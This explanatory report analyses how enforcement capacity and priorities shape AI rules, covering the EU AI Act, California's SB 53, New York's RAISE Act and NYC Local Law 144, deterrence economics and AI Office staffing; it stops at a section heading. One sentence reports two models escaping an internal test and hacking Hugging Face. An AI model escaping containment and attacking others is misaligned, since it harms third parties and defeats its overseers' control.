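# How enforcement capacity and priorities shape what AI rules achieve

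## What it takes to enforce an AI rule

Rules on artificial intelligence set out what companies, employers and public bodies must do, disclose or avoid when they build, sell or use AI systems. To enforce such a rule, someone has to find out that a company has broken it, prove the breach, and make the company pay or change its conduct. Where nobody does this, companies may still comply out of caution or because their customers expect it, but the penalties in the statute give them little reason to.

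In his 1910 essay "Law in Books and Law in Action", the American legal scholar Roscoe Pound distinguished the rules written in statutes and judgments from the rules that officials and courts apply in practice. AI regulation is still so new that, although many rules have been written, officials and courts have applied few of them so far.

### Four AI laws

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for those who supply or use "high-risk" systems. It sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market, supervise most AI systems, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*,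 fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, whichever is higher in each case.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Only the state Attorney General can sue over a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

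New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, puts nearly the same duties on the same class of companies but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

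New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless each tool has had a bias audit within the past year, a summary of the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

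### From the rule to the remedy

Suppose a city requires every landlord who scores rental applicants with software to have it tested for racial bias each year and publish the result. A company that rents out 4,000 flats buys a scoring tool and never has it tested.

First, the ordinance has to apply. If it covers only software that "replaces" human judgement, and a company employee clicks "approve" under every score, the company's lawyers will argue that it doesn't. If it does apply, someone has to notice the violation, which is hard because the letters sent to rejected applicants don't mention software. Suppose one applicant works it out and complains. The housing department, which already has a backlog of complaints about broken boilers, must decide whether to open a case. If it does, it asks for the testing records, and the vendor refuses, calling them trade secrets. Months later, the department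 gets a two-page memo from a consultant, which the company calls a test. The department then needs someone who can explain to a judge why the memo doesn't qualify. The judge agrees and imposes a fine of $500, which is less than a real test would have cost. Or the fine is large and the company promises to test the tool next spring, but nobody checks whether it does.

If any one step fails, the applicants are no better off than before, even though the ordinance's wording hasn't changed.

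Enforcing an AI rule involves seven steps: coverage, detection, opening a case, evidence, proof, sanction and a check on the remedy. If each succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chance that a violation ends in a checked remedy is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If six of them succeed 95% of the time but only one violation in ten is detected, the chance falls to about 7%. A larger fine raises the expected penalty (the probability of a sanction multiplied by its size), but it does not uncover more violations. These figures are only illustrative because real steps are not independent, and an agency with good investigators will tend to do well at several of them. Judging by the figures, the weakest step probably deserves the most attention, and it is often an early one.

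The four laws handle these steps differently. The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development done before a system or model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. SB 53 has a similar gap. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), two OpenAI models escaped an internal test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face without triggering any duty under the law.

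Detection depends heavily on people outside the agency. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city department's page on Local Law 144, invites the public to report employers who skipped the audit, the published summary or the notices. The AI Act likewise lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority. Complaint-driven enforcement, which starts only when someone reports a suspected violation, works best where the victim can see the violation. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, do most of their risky work out of public view. SB 53 therefore relies on the developers' own incident reports and on their staff, and it forbids retaliation against safety employees who report a violation to the Attorney General. The RAISE Act has no such protection, as the law firm Davis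 Polk pointed out.

Agencies have some discretion over which incident reports they review. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. The same rules will apply to New York's new office.

The AI Act gives the Commission strong power to obtain evidence. It can fine the maker of a general-purpose model for withholding documents or refusing access to the model for an evaluation, separately from any fine for the underlying breach. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years.

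A rule can lack sanctions for some of the developers it covers. SB 53 requires even developers below the $500 million revenue line to publish basic transparency reports and report critical incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. Sanctions can also be very small. The Rules of the City of New York set the penalty for a first violation of Local Law 144 at $375.

### Who does the enforcing

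A few authorities exist specifically for AI. The AI Office has sole authority over the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the July 2026 amendments extended its authority to AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. New York's office in the Department of Financial Services will also specialize in AI, and the large developers will pay its costs in proportionate shares. Offices like these can build expertise, but they deal with a handful of very large companies and depend on those companies for much of their information.

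Most AI rules fall to agencies that already had other duties. Market surveillance authorities originate in European product-safety law. New York City's department enforces many kinds of consumer and workplace rules, including those on hiring software. The US Federal Trade Commission applies general bans on deceptive and unfair business practices to AI products, without a specific AI statute.

In the American states, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, usually enforces AI rules. Texas left enforcement of its AI law to that office alone, according to Daily Journal's *California's AI laws are setting national trend*. California mostly does the same. Of the AI and privacy bills from its 2026 session, only the one on companion chatbots lets a harmed child or the child's parents sue, and all the others leave enforcement to state agencies or the Attorney General, according to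 WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The right of affected people to sue over a violation is called a private right of action. It adds enforcers whose willingness to act does not depend on an agency's budget or a politician's wishes. It also encourages weak suits brought for a settlement, which is one reason businesses lobby against it. The RAISE Act expressly creates no such right.

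Courts have a role in enforcing all of these laws, but at different stages. California's Attorney General has to win a civil action before a developer owes anything under SB 53. The European Commission can fine a model maker itself after setting out preliminary findings and hearing the company; the Court of Justice of the European Union may then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. New York uses both approaches. Its new office can, after a hearing, fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement, but the Attorney General has to sue to obtain the million-dollar penalties.

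### "Cannot" and "will not"

A rule may go unenforced because the responsible authority lacks the capacity to enforce it or because enforcing it is not a priority. Enforcement capacity is the staff, money, technical skill, legal powers and information that an authority has for finding and proving violations. Enforcement priorities are the choices that the authority or its political superiors make about which violations to pursue.

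Europe is a fairly clear case of missing enforcement capacity. Member states had to name their authorities and contact points under the AI Act by August 2, 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list held contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, as Marcelin reported in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). In a country that has not decided who should receive complaints about AI systems, people have no obvious place to send them. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that national governance frameworks were late in the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that governments also currently struggle to pay for the deep technical expertise needed to supervise AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. California's Attorney General appears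 to think his own office needs more expertise too, since he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

Priorities are harder to observe, because an authority that has decided to leave a violation alone seldom announces it. Some selectivity is unavoidable and useful, since an agency that pursued late paperwork as hard as dangerous products would waste its staff. But when companies learn that a whole category of violation carries no consequence, everyone treats the conduct as permitted even though the rule still forbids it.

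A rough way to tell whether capacity or priorities kept an authority from enforcing a rule is to ask whether it would open the case if it had twice the staff and all the technical skill it could want. If it would, capacity was the obstacle. But budgets are themselves political choices. A legislature that passes an AI law and then declines to fund the agency has set a priority, even though the agency's staff will experience it as a lack of capacity. The distinction still matters because training and money help an authority that is willing to act, but not one whose superiors have told it not to, in which case someone else has to enforce the rule.

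### The claim and its rivals

Enforcement is one of several explanations for why companies do what AI rules ask, and each of the others has some evidence in its favour. The points above could suggest a stronger claim, that enforcement decides what AI rules achieve and the text matters much less. On this view, a mediocre rule with a capable and willing authority behind it will change more conduct than an excellent rule without one.

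One of them is clear drafting. The Hugging Face incident is awkward for the strong claim, because more investigators could not have enforced a duty that did not apply. Drafting also affects how much work enforcement takes. A duty that outsiders can check from a website is far easier to enforce than one that depends on a company's internal records. California's legislators seem to have had this in mind in SB 53, which directs the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends new definitions of who is covered, to aim for ones that parties other than the developer can verify.

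Professional norms may lead companies to do much of what a law would require before any law exists. In the findings that open SB 53, the legislature stated that the major developers had already made it an industry practice to write and publish safety frameworks. If so, a company that publishes one today might have done so anyway, in which case it would be a mistake to credit the law or the fear of a fine. In the same finding, the legislature added that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, so the norms had evidently not reached everyone.

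Reputation works much like norms, but the pressure comes from outsiders. A company that publicly breaks a published commitment risks losing face, and perhaps staff and investors. Transparency laws rely on this, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But publication alone may not be enough, because a false claim can hurt a company's reputation only after someone finds out that it is false, which takes capacity. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as letting developers design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what the developers claim about them.

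Customers can be stricter than the state. A bank that buys an AI system may require test results in the contract, and the supplier will produce them even if no regulator has asked. Civil liability, the duty to compensate people one has harmed, gives companies another reason to be careful, and it often does not depend on the AI statute. The RAISE Act, for example, creates no private right of action but leaves rights and remedies under other laws untouched. Of the rival explanations, liability is the hardest to separate from enforcement, because a lawsuit by an injured person is itself a form of enforcement. The claim that enforcement shapes what AI rules achieve is more precise, and easier to test, if "enforcement" means action by public authorities or by private plaintiffs who sue over a breach of the AI rule itself.

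The explanations make different predictions. If enforcement is decisive, compliance should rise and fall with the authorities' activity even when the text stays the same, and it should be poor where nobody is checking. Compliance should be high even where the authority is inactive if norms, reputation or customers are decisive. The AI Act gives 27 sets of national authorities the same text to enforce, and Marcelin reported researchers' concern that enforcement will be uneven among them. Comparing those countries would be an imperfect test, because suppliers tend to sell the same product across the Union, so one strict authority could change what people get in countries whose own authority has done nothing.

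## How the chance and size of a penalty affect compliance

Economists usually treat breaking a rule as a choice like any other and ask what it is worth to the person or company making it. The economist Gary Becker worked out this approach in a 1968 essay. In the essay's reprint, *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a person commits an offence if they expect more utility (satisfaction of any kind) from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. Differences in benefits and costs are enough to explain why some people offend, without assuming that they have worse motives than others. Becker intended the model for tax evasion and white-collar crime as much as for robbery. It suits companies fairly well because they already track their costs.

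For a company that cares only about money, the model comes down to one inequality. Let g be what the company gains by violating a rule, including the compliance costs it avoids. Let p be the probability that an authority sanctions it, and F the size of the sanction. The company violates if

g > p × F.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Dividing g by F gives the break-even probability, above which violating no longer pays. In a review of environmental enforcement, Heyes points out that compliance costs some firms more than others. Those that can comply cheaply do so, and the rest take the risk. A somewhat higher fine will therefore tend to make a few more firms comply rather than a whole industry.

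The probability p of a penalty depends on every step from coverage to sanction, so it is lower than the chance of an inspection. The company has to guess p, and it acts on that guess even when the guess is wrong.

Doubling p while halving F leaves the expected penalty unchanged. In Becker's fuller model the two changes can still have different effects, because people care about risk. An offender's expected utility is

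p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence and U converts money into utility. Someone who dislikes risk worries more about a rare, ruinous fine than about a frequent, small one, and so responds more to F. Someone who likes risk responds more to p. Judges have long believed that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment, and Becker drew the slightly odd conclusion that, if they are right, offenders must on balance enjoy taking risks. It may simply be that people pay little attention to penalties they have never seen anyone receive.

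If offenders are neutral about risk, the model implies that society does best by catching almost nobody and fining those few enormously. This is because inspectors and courts cost money, while a fine only transfers it.

### Why complete enforcement costs too much

George Stigler, Becker's colleague at the University of Chicago, took up this problem in 1970. Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (reprinted 1974) defines the goal of enforcement as the degree of compliance that a society believes it can afford. With enough police officers, a state could identify almost every speeding car, but it doesn't try because catching the last few speeders would cost far more than the harm they cause others. An authority should expand enforcement until another dollar spent prevents only a dollar of harm, and it will normally reach that point while some violations remain. A few unpunished breaches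 of an AI law are therefore poor evidence that enforcement has failed.

Stigler also explained why very large fines are a bad substitute for inspectors. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction gives an expected penalty of $100, and a larger fine would raise that figure without the expense of more inspectors. But offenders also decide how serious an offence to commit, so penalties have to rise with the harm to discourage worse offences, an effect Stigler called marginal deterrence. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he wrote, he may as well take $5,000. An AI authority that imposed the maximum fine for a late form would have no heavier penalty left to deter a developer that was thinking of hiding a dangerous incident.

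Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence as well, because it reduces what people gain by obeying. This is a particular worry for AI rules with vague terms. A company has less reason to make an honest effort to comply if it expects to be fined either way.

Stigler suggested setting the penalty for fraudulent textile labelling at the harm plus the cost of enforcement, divided by the probability of detection. Suppose a violation does $2 million of harm, enforcement costs $500,000, and the authority catches one violator in five. The fine should then be $12.5 million. At that detection rate, a fine of $1 million would be right only if harm and enforcement costs totalled $200,000.

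Stigler had little faith in the figures agencies published about their own work. The US Federal Trade Commission reported that in fiscal 1966 it inspected 12,625 plants for truthful labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases, at a cost of about $1.27 million plus overhead. Readers could not tell from those figures whether the commission was doing too much or too little. He thought agencies often sought many easy cases to improve their record, when they should have pursued frequent violators and those who did the most damage.

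Stigler thought it was useful that a legislature could weaken a prohibition by cutting the enforcement budget, which is easier than repealing the law. He also noted that regulated businesses may lobby to keep an agency's budget down, or create so much work for the agency that it has to give up other tasks. In Becker's model the government chooses p, but in practice the companies it regulates have some influence over p.

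### Three calculations with AI penalties

The maximum penalties in these examples come from actual laws. The gains are invented.

A hypothetical New York employer uses a hiring tool covered by Local Law 144 and saves $50,000 a year by keeping silent about it. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers' behaviour under the law, gives the theoretical maximum penalty for a full year of violation as $547,500, based on the top rate of $1,500 a day. The employer has a financial reason to stay silent unless it thinks the chance of that penalty is above the break-even point of about 9% ($50,000 divided by $547,500).

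However, few employers would expect to pay the maximum. If the city collected a single first-violation penalty of $375, an employer certain to pay it would still gain $49,625. Employers also can't easily work out F, because the statute does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. The gain is uncertain too, because, as *Null Compliance* points out, a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's penalties, and a published audit may supply the evidence for one. If silence were worth $200,000, the break-even probability would rise to 37%.

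*Illustration 2: a large model maker in the EU.* A company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion can save €30 million by ignoring one of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million, so the chance of a fine (p) must exceed 5% to deter the company. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of the maximum, p must exceed 50%.

Releasing a model sooner can be worth more than the compliance cost saved. If skipping the work also lets the company release a model a week earlier, and the model earns €10 million a day, the extra €70 million raises the total gain to €100 million. The break-even probability then rises to about 17%, even at the maximum fine. The maximum fine also depends on turnover. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, it is €30 million, so a saving of €30 million would offset the fine even if the company were certain to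 receive it.

As a third illustration, suppose a developer in California gains $5 million by violating SB 53, which has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The break-even probability is 500%, so even a certain penalty would not deter the developer. The RAISE Act's maximum of $3 million for repeat violations would not be enough either. If the Attorney General could prove six violations of SB 53, the maximum would rise to $6 million, and the probability of a penalty would have to exceed 83% to deter the developer.

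A developer that breaks a rule can lose business as well as pay a fine. If a proven breach led to a $1 million fine and the loss of a $50 million contract, the developer would lose $51 million in total, and the break-even probability would be just under 10%. Nearly all the deterrence would come from the risk of losing the customer, which would still depend on someone proving the breach.

### How violators protect one another

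An authority with a fixed budget can handle only so many cases, so the chance that an offence leads to conviction, p, depends on how many firms break the rule. Becker wrote the number of convictions as p × O, where O is the number of offences. If convictions stay constant, p falls as offences rise.

Suppose an authority oversees 100 firms and can carry out ten inspections a year. Its information is good enough that each inspection finds a different violator, who is then fined. Every firm complies if its chance of being fined for a violation is above 20% and violates if it is below. When all 100 violate, ten are fined, so the chance is 10% and no firm has a reason to change. When 60 violate, the chance is 16.7%, which is still too low, so the other 40 begin to violate too.

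With 50 violators, p is exactly at the 20% threshold. With fewer, p rises above it, reaching 25% at 40 violators and 50% at 20. More firms then stop violating, and compliance sustains itself without the authority hiring anyone or changing the fine.

The same rule, fine and staff can thus produce general compliance or de facto legalisation, in which everyone treats forbidden conduct as permitted because nobody expects a consequence. The outcome depends on what happened in earlier years. An authority facing 100 violators could bring them into compliance with 21 inspections in a single year, provided that the firms knew about the inspections in advance and believed the threat. Ten a year would then be enough to maintain compliance. But a year without inspections could lead to violations throughout a compliant industry, and resuming ten a year would not restore compliance.

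All this assumes that inspectors know which firms are violating. If they chose ten firms by lottery, each firm's chance of a visit would be 10% however many others were violating. But a violator's chance of a penalty would again fall as violations increased if the shortage came later in the process, for instance if the authority had enough inspectors but could take only ten cases to court.

### What inspections and fines did in other fields

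These ideas are hard to test because inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble. Simply comparing inspected workplaces with others could therefore make inspections look as though they caused accidents. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided this problem by studying inspections that the authorities had assigned at random. They compared 409 inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, according to Levine's (2012) testimony to a US House of Representatives committee. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

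The same team then studied a much larger federal programme, in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, used a lottery to choose which especially hazardous workplaces to inspect. The sample covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to the funder's summary, Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, workplaces picked by the lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those not picked, over the inspection year and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the picked workplaces, and the estimated reduction there was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, a result at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

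In the later journal article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. An inspection cost OSHA roughly $3,400, so preventing one serious injury cost about $4,250 on the earlier estimate and $1,400 on the later one. Both look cheap, but the effect on any one workplace was modest, and most workplaces are never inspected. The researchers noted in The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) that agencies can inspect only a tiny proportion of the sites they oversee. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect.

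It isn't clear how much of this reduction in injuries is due to deterrence. An inspector who points out an unguarded saw may prevent an injury even if nobody fears a fine. These studies also compare inspected workplaces with uninspected ones. If news of an inspection scared nearby employers into fixing their own saws, injuries would fall in both groups, and the comparison would not include that part of the benefit.

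Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, looked for this effect on neighbours. They followed 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills, which had to report every month how much they discharged of two kinds of water pollution. From 1988 to 1996 the mills committed 423 violations. The authorities imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000, or about $2,700 per violation. They also carried out 2,132 inspections and took 44 formal steps short of a fine, such as notices of noncompliance.

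The researchers found that one additional fine by the responsible authority against any mill in a state reduced the statewide probability of a violation by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the reduction came from a general effect on every mill, and the fined mill reacted only slightly more than the others. The general effect faded to 27% in the second year. Formal warnings had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had a much smaller effect than an extra fine.

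The size of a fine seems to have mattered less than whether the regulator imposed one. A 1% larger fine reduced the probability of a violation by only 0.11%, so doubling it would have cut violations by about 7%. Shimshack and Ward attribute this pattern to mills learning how willing their regulator is to punish them. Mills raise their estimate when they see a fine and lower it when violations go unpunished.

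The two-thirds reduction calls for some caution because it is based on only 24 fines, which were not assigned at random. A run of violations might lead to a fine and then end by itself, making the fine look more effective than it was. The researchers adjusted for each mill's record and for violations that persisted from month to month, and a simple comparison of years with and without a recent fine gave a similar figure, 62%. A real effect is therefore likely, but its exact size is much less certain. Violations were also rare to begin with, with just over 2% of the mills in breach in an average month, so a two-thirds reduction would leave fewer than 1% in breach.

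### High compliance with rare penalties

Most of the paper mills complied in most months, even though an expected cost of $2,700 per violation seems too small to make them do so. The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation for this kind of behaviour in 1988, and others named the puzzle after him. According to *Regulatory dealing*, a later paper on the subject, the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violators it observed, and those it did pursue faced expected penalties that were small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms complied a good part of the time.

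Harrington's answer was that regulators treat a firm according to its record. Suppose compliance costs a firm $60,000 a year. Firms with clean records are on a relaxed list, and inspectors visit one in ten of them each year. Inspectors only warn a violator on this list, but they move it to a strict list. They visit half the firms on the strict list each year and fine violators $100,000. A firm on the strict list that passes an inspection returns to the relaxed one.

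The expected fine on the strict list is $50,000 a year, less than the cost of complying, so Becker's inequality applied one year at a time predicts a violation. But a firm that keeps violating stays on the strict list and pays an average of $50,000 a year indefinitely. If it complies, it returns to the relaxed list after about two years and can then violate for about ten more before an inspector catches it, which lowers its average cost to $10,000 a year. The firm therefore complies one year in six and never pays a fine. A regulator could get more compliance by inspecting firms on the relaxed list more often.

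People may not weigh the chance and size of a penalty carefully. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had laboratory participants move between two groups that differed in the chance of inspection and the size of the fine. Compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts, and the researchers could explain the difference by assuming that participants made mistakes. *Regulatory dealing* offers an alternative to Harrington's explanation, in which an agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere, so an agency that looks lax may be bargaining hard.

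The puzzle Harrington saw in firms' compliance may be smaller than he thought. In Norway, inspectors visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found, yet serious violations seemed fairly rare. In *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, Nyborg and Telle (2006) found that the authorities were lax about minor violations and that these were common, roughly as Becker would have predicted. In an earlier version, *A dissolving paradox*, they argued that researchers had not documented the puzzle well. Average compliance figures can mislead if they mix minor breaches, which nobody punishes, with serious ones that firms have good reason to avoid.

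An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat more than doubled inspections at a group of industrial plants, but compliance rose only slightly. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a sample of 960 plants, assigning 481 to extra inspections and leaving 479 as a comparison group. According to the research centre J-PAL's summary of the trial, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each plant in the first group would get a visit in the first quarter and have a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year.

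Duflo and colleagues blamed poor targeting of the extra inspections. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most up to ten times a year. The extra inspections went to randomly chosen plants and found fewer extreme violators. In simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants.

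Differences in which sites were inspected help reconcile the Gujarat result with the OSHA studies. OSHA's lottery chose among workplaces already listed as the most hazardous, while the Gujarat lottery sent inspectors to many plants that the regulator had decided to leave alone, often with some reason. An inspection that finds pollution slightly above the limit and leads to no punishment barely changes the chance of a penalty, so doubling the number of visits can leave the expected penalty almost unchanged.

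### From paper mills to AI developers

The effect of one fine on other firms is probably the finding that applies best to AI. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and their lawyers would read about a competitor's fine the same day. Under a new law, each company is largely guessing at the chance of a penalty, so one fine could change its estimate more than it changed a paper mill's. If a developer openly misses a deadline and nothing happens, the others will probably lower their estimates.

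How much other developers learn from a fine will depend on the breach. Paper mills had numerical limits on their discharges, so when one was fined, nearby mills knew what it had done wrong. A fine for failing to publish a safety framework would be just as easy to understand. If an authority fined a developer because its risk assessment was "inadequate", others might not know what to fix and might just hire the same consultant as a company that had avoided a fine.

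The workplace-safety percentages do not carry over to frontier AI laws. They are averages across thousands of sites, where researchers could count injuries. An average across five developers would not be useful, and the harms these laws mainly aim to prevent are rare and possibly very large. An authority might inspect all five developers every year and still not know whether it had prevented any harm. The OSHA results are more relevant to laws that cover many ordinary users of AI, such as employers with hiring software, although a biased score is harder for an inspector to detect than an unguarded saw.

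When there are only five companies, inspectors have little difficulty choosing which to visit, which was the main problem in Gujarat. But they still have poor information for deciding which model to test and which of several million internal documents to request. If they choose badly, a second visit will add about as much as the random inspections did in Gujarat.

Frontier developers are too few to go unnoticed among many violators, but one can still overload an authority by making its own case take much more work. Suppose an authority has one team of litigators, each case takes the team a year, and all five developers are in breach. Each developer then faces a 20% chance of a sanction that year, the same as if 50 violators faced ten inspections. A developer that contests every request for documents lowers p for the other four as well as for itself.

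Evidence that mills reported their emissions honestly transfers poorly to AI developers. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported lower emissions when no inspector was present, but employees who falsified those reports risked prison, and some inspectors took their own samples from the pipes. SB 53 also relies on self-reporting, but its civil penalties fall on the developer rather than on individual employees, and nobody can independently check most of what a developer might leave out, as inspectors could by sampling the water. A low number of reported incidents would therefore be weaker evidence of compliance than the mills' records were.

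Harrington's relaxed and strict lists could help an authority that supervises hundreds of employers. They would help less with frontier developers, since an authority would be unwise to put any of them on a relaxed list and then wait years to discover a violation. The authority could still reward a good record with fewer requests for documents or quicker answers. The kind of bargaining described in *Regulatory dealing* also seems likely, because the AI Office and a few large companies will deal with each other for years. The office might overlook late paperwork from a company that gives its evaluators good access, and outsiders would have trouble telling this from weak enforcement.

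Small fines worked on paper mills partly because a mill that ignored the first could expect more, and perhaps larger ones. The average fine was $48,000, but the largest was $600,000. Under SB 53, a developer that sees a competitor pay $1 million for a single violation learns that a fine is more likely than it thought, but no larger. If breaking the same duty once is worth $5 million to the developer, and a proven breach would cost it nothing besides the fine, it still has no financial reason to comply.

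## Staff, money and expertise at the agencies that enforce AI rules

Whether a violation leads to a penalty depends partly on how many people an authority can assign to the case and whether they understand the technology well enough to question the company's claims. Most of the bodies set up to supervise AI are small, new or still hiring. Their staff figures are easy to misread because some include people who do no enforcement and others include unfilled posts.

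### The European AI Office

In May 2024 the European Commission announced that its new AI Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That November, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported a plan for 53 more staff to handle the extra work of centralising enforcement in Brussels and to manage a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

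In 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a Polish member of the European Parliament that the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff. The member had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that over 40 of the staff worked in the office's AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The office reached the size planned for its first day more than a year late.

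Many of these people don't work on enforcement. The European Commission also expects the office to promote AI in Europe and to represent the EU's approach abroad, and the original plan had separate divisions for research, international work and strategy. The group that evaluates the most capable models is much smaller. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put it at 36 people in late July 2026, days before the Commission's powers over model makers took effect. This is probably the safety unit that Virkkunen said had over 40 people, counted on a different date or without some temporary staff. A New York Times report from September, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), gave a figure of about 40 and found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement.

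The office is now adding people on temporary contracts. Nair (2026), in *The Enforcement Desk*, counted 40 such posts for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, and put the office's total at about 165 including them. That total seems to start from the old figure of 125. Starting from Virkkunen's figure, the total would be more than 180 if the office fills every post and nobody leaves. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, described an expansion by 38 people on July 31, which is probably the same recruitment drive. If so, the new staff could not have started by August 2, when the powers took effect, because the European Commission (2026) accepted applications until September 8.

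### How many people would be enough

The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph (2026) reported in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Eight think tanks have since called for the same number in an open letter to the Commission, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had asked for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone.

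Christoph reports Pour Demain's finding that projected staff and budgets look inadequate, but not the workload estimates behind the figure of 160. A rough calculation with invented workloads gives some idea of whether that figure is reasonable. Suppose that ten developers each release three major models a year and that a proper evaluation takes four people six weeks, or 24 person-weeks. Suppose also that 24 of the unit's 36 people can do this work, for 44 weeks a year, and that they spend half their time reading documents, answering complaints and writing guidance. That leaves 528 person-weeks, enough to evaluate 22 of the 30 new models. If one developer fights an investigation that occupies eight of these people for the whole year, it takes 352 of those person-weeks, and the remaining 176 are enough for seven models.

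A unit of 160 with the same mix of staff would have about 2,350 person-weeks for evaluations and investigations. It could evaluate all 30 models and still staff four investigations of that size. If each evaluation took three times as long, the 30 models would use up 2,160 person-weeks, leaving too few for even one such investigation. Whether 160 staff is generous or barely enough therefore depends heavily on how long a proper evaluation takes, and the office has little experience of that so far. The workload is also growing, and Christoph warned that the office's added responsibility for some AI systems would stretch it further.

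The office can start work quickly even at its present size. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The news site Forkast reported that more than 30 companies received them and that the questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. Sending 30 letters takes few people, but a unit of 36 has only about one person per company to read the answers, check them and notice what is missing.

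AI Founders concluded that enforcement would for now be selective and start from complaints, so Czech companies should worry more about being reported than about a random audit. It expected systematic checks once the team reached even half of the 160. That expectation is plausible for model makers but less convincing for the hospitals and employers the site was addressing. National authorities supervise most of the systems they use, and hiring in Brussels would not give those authorities any inspectors.

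### National authorities in the EU

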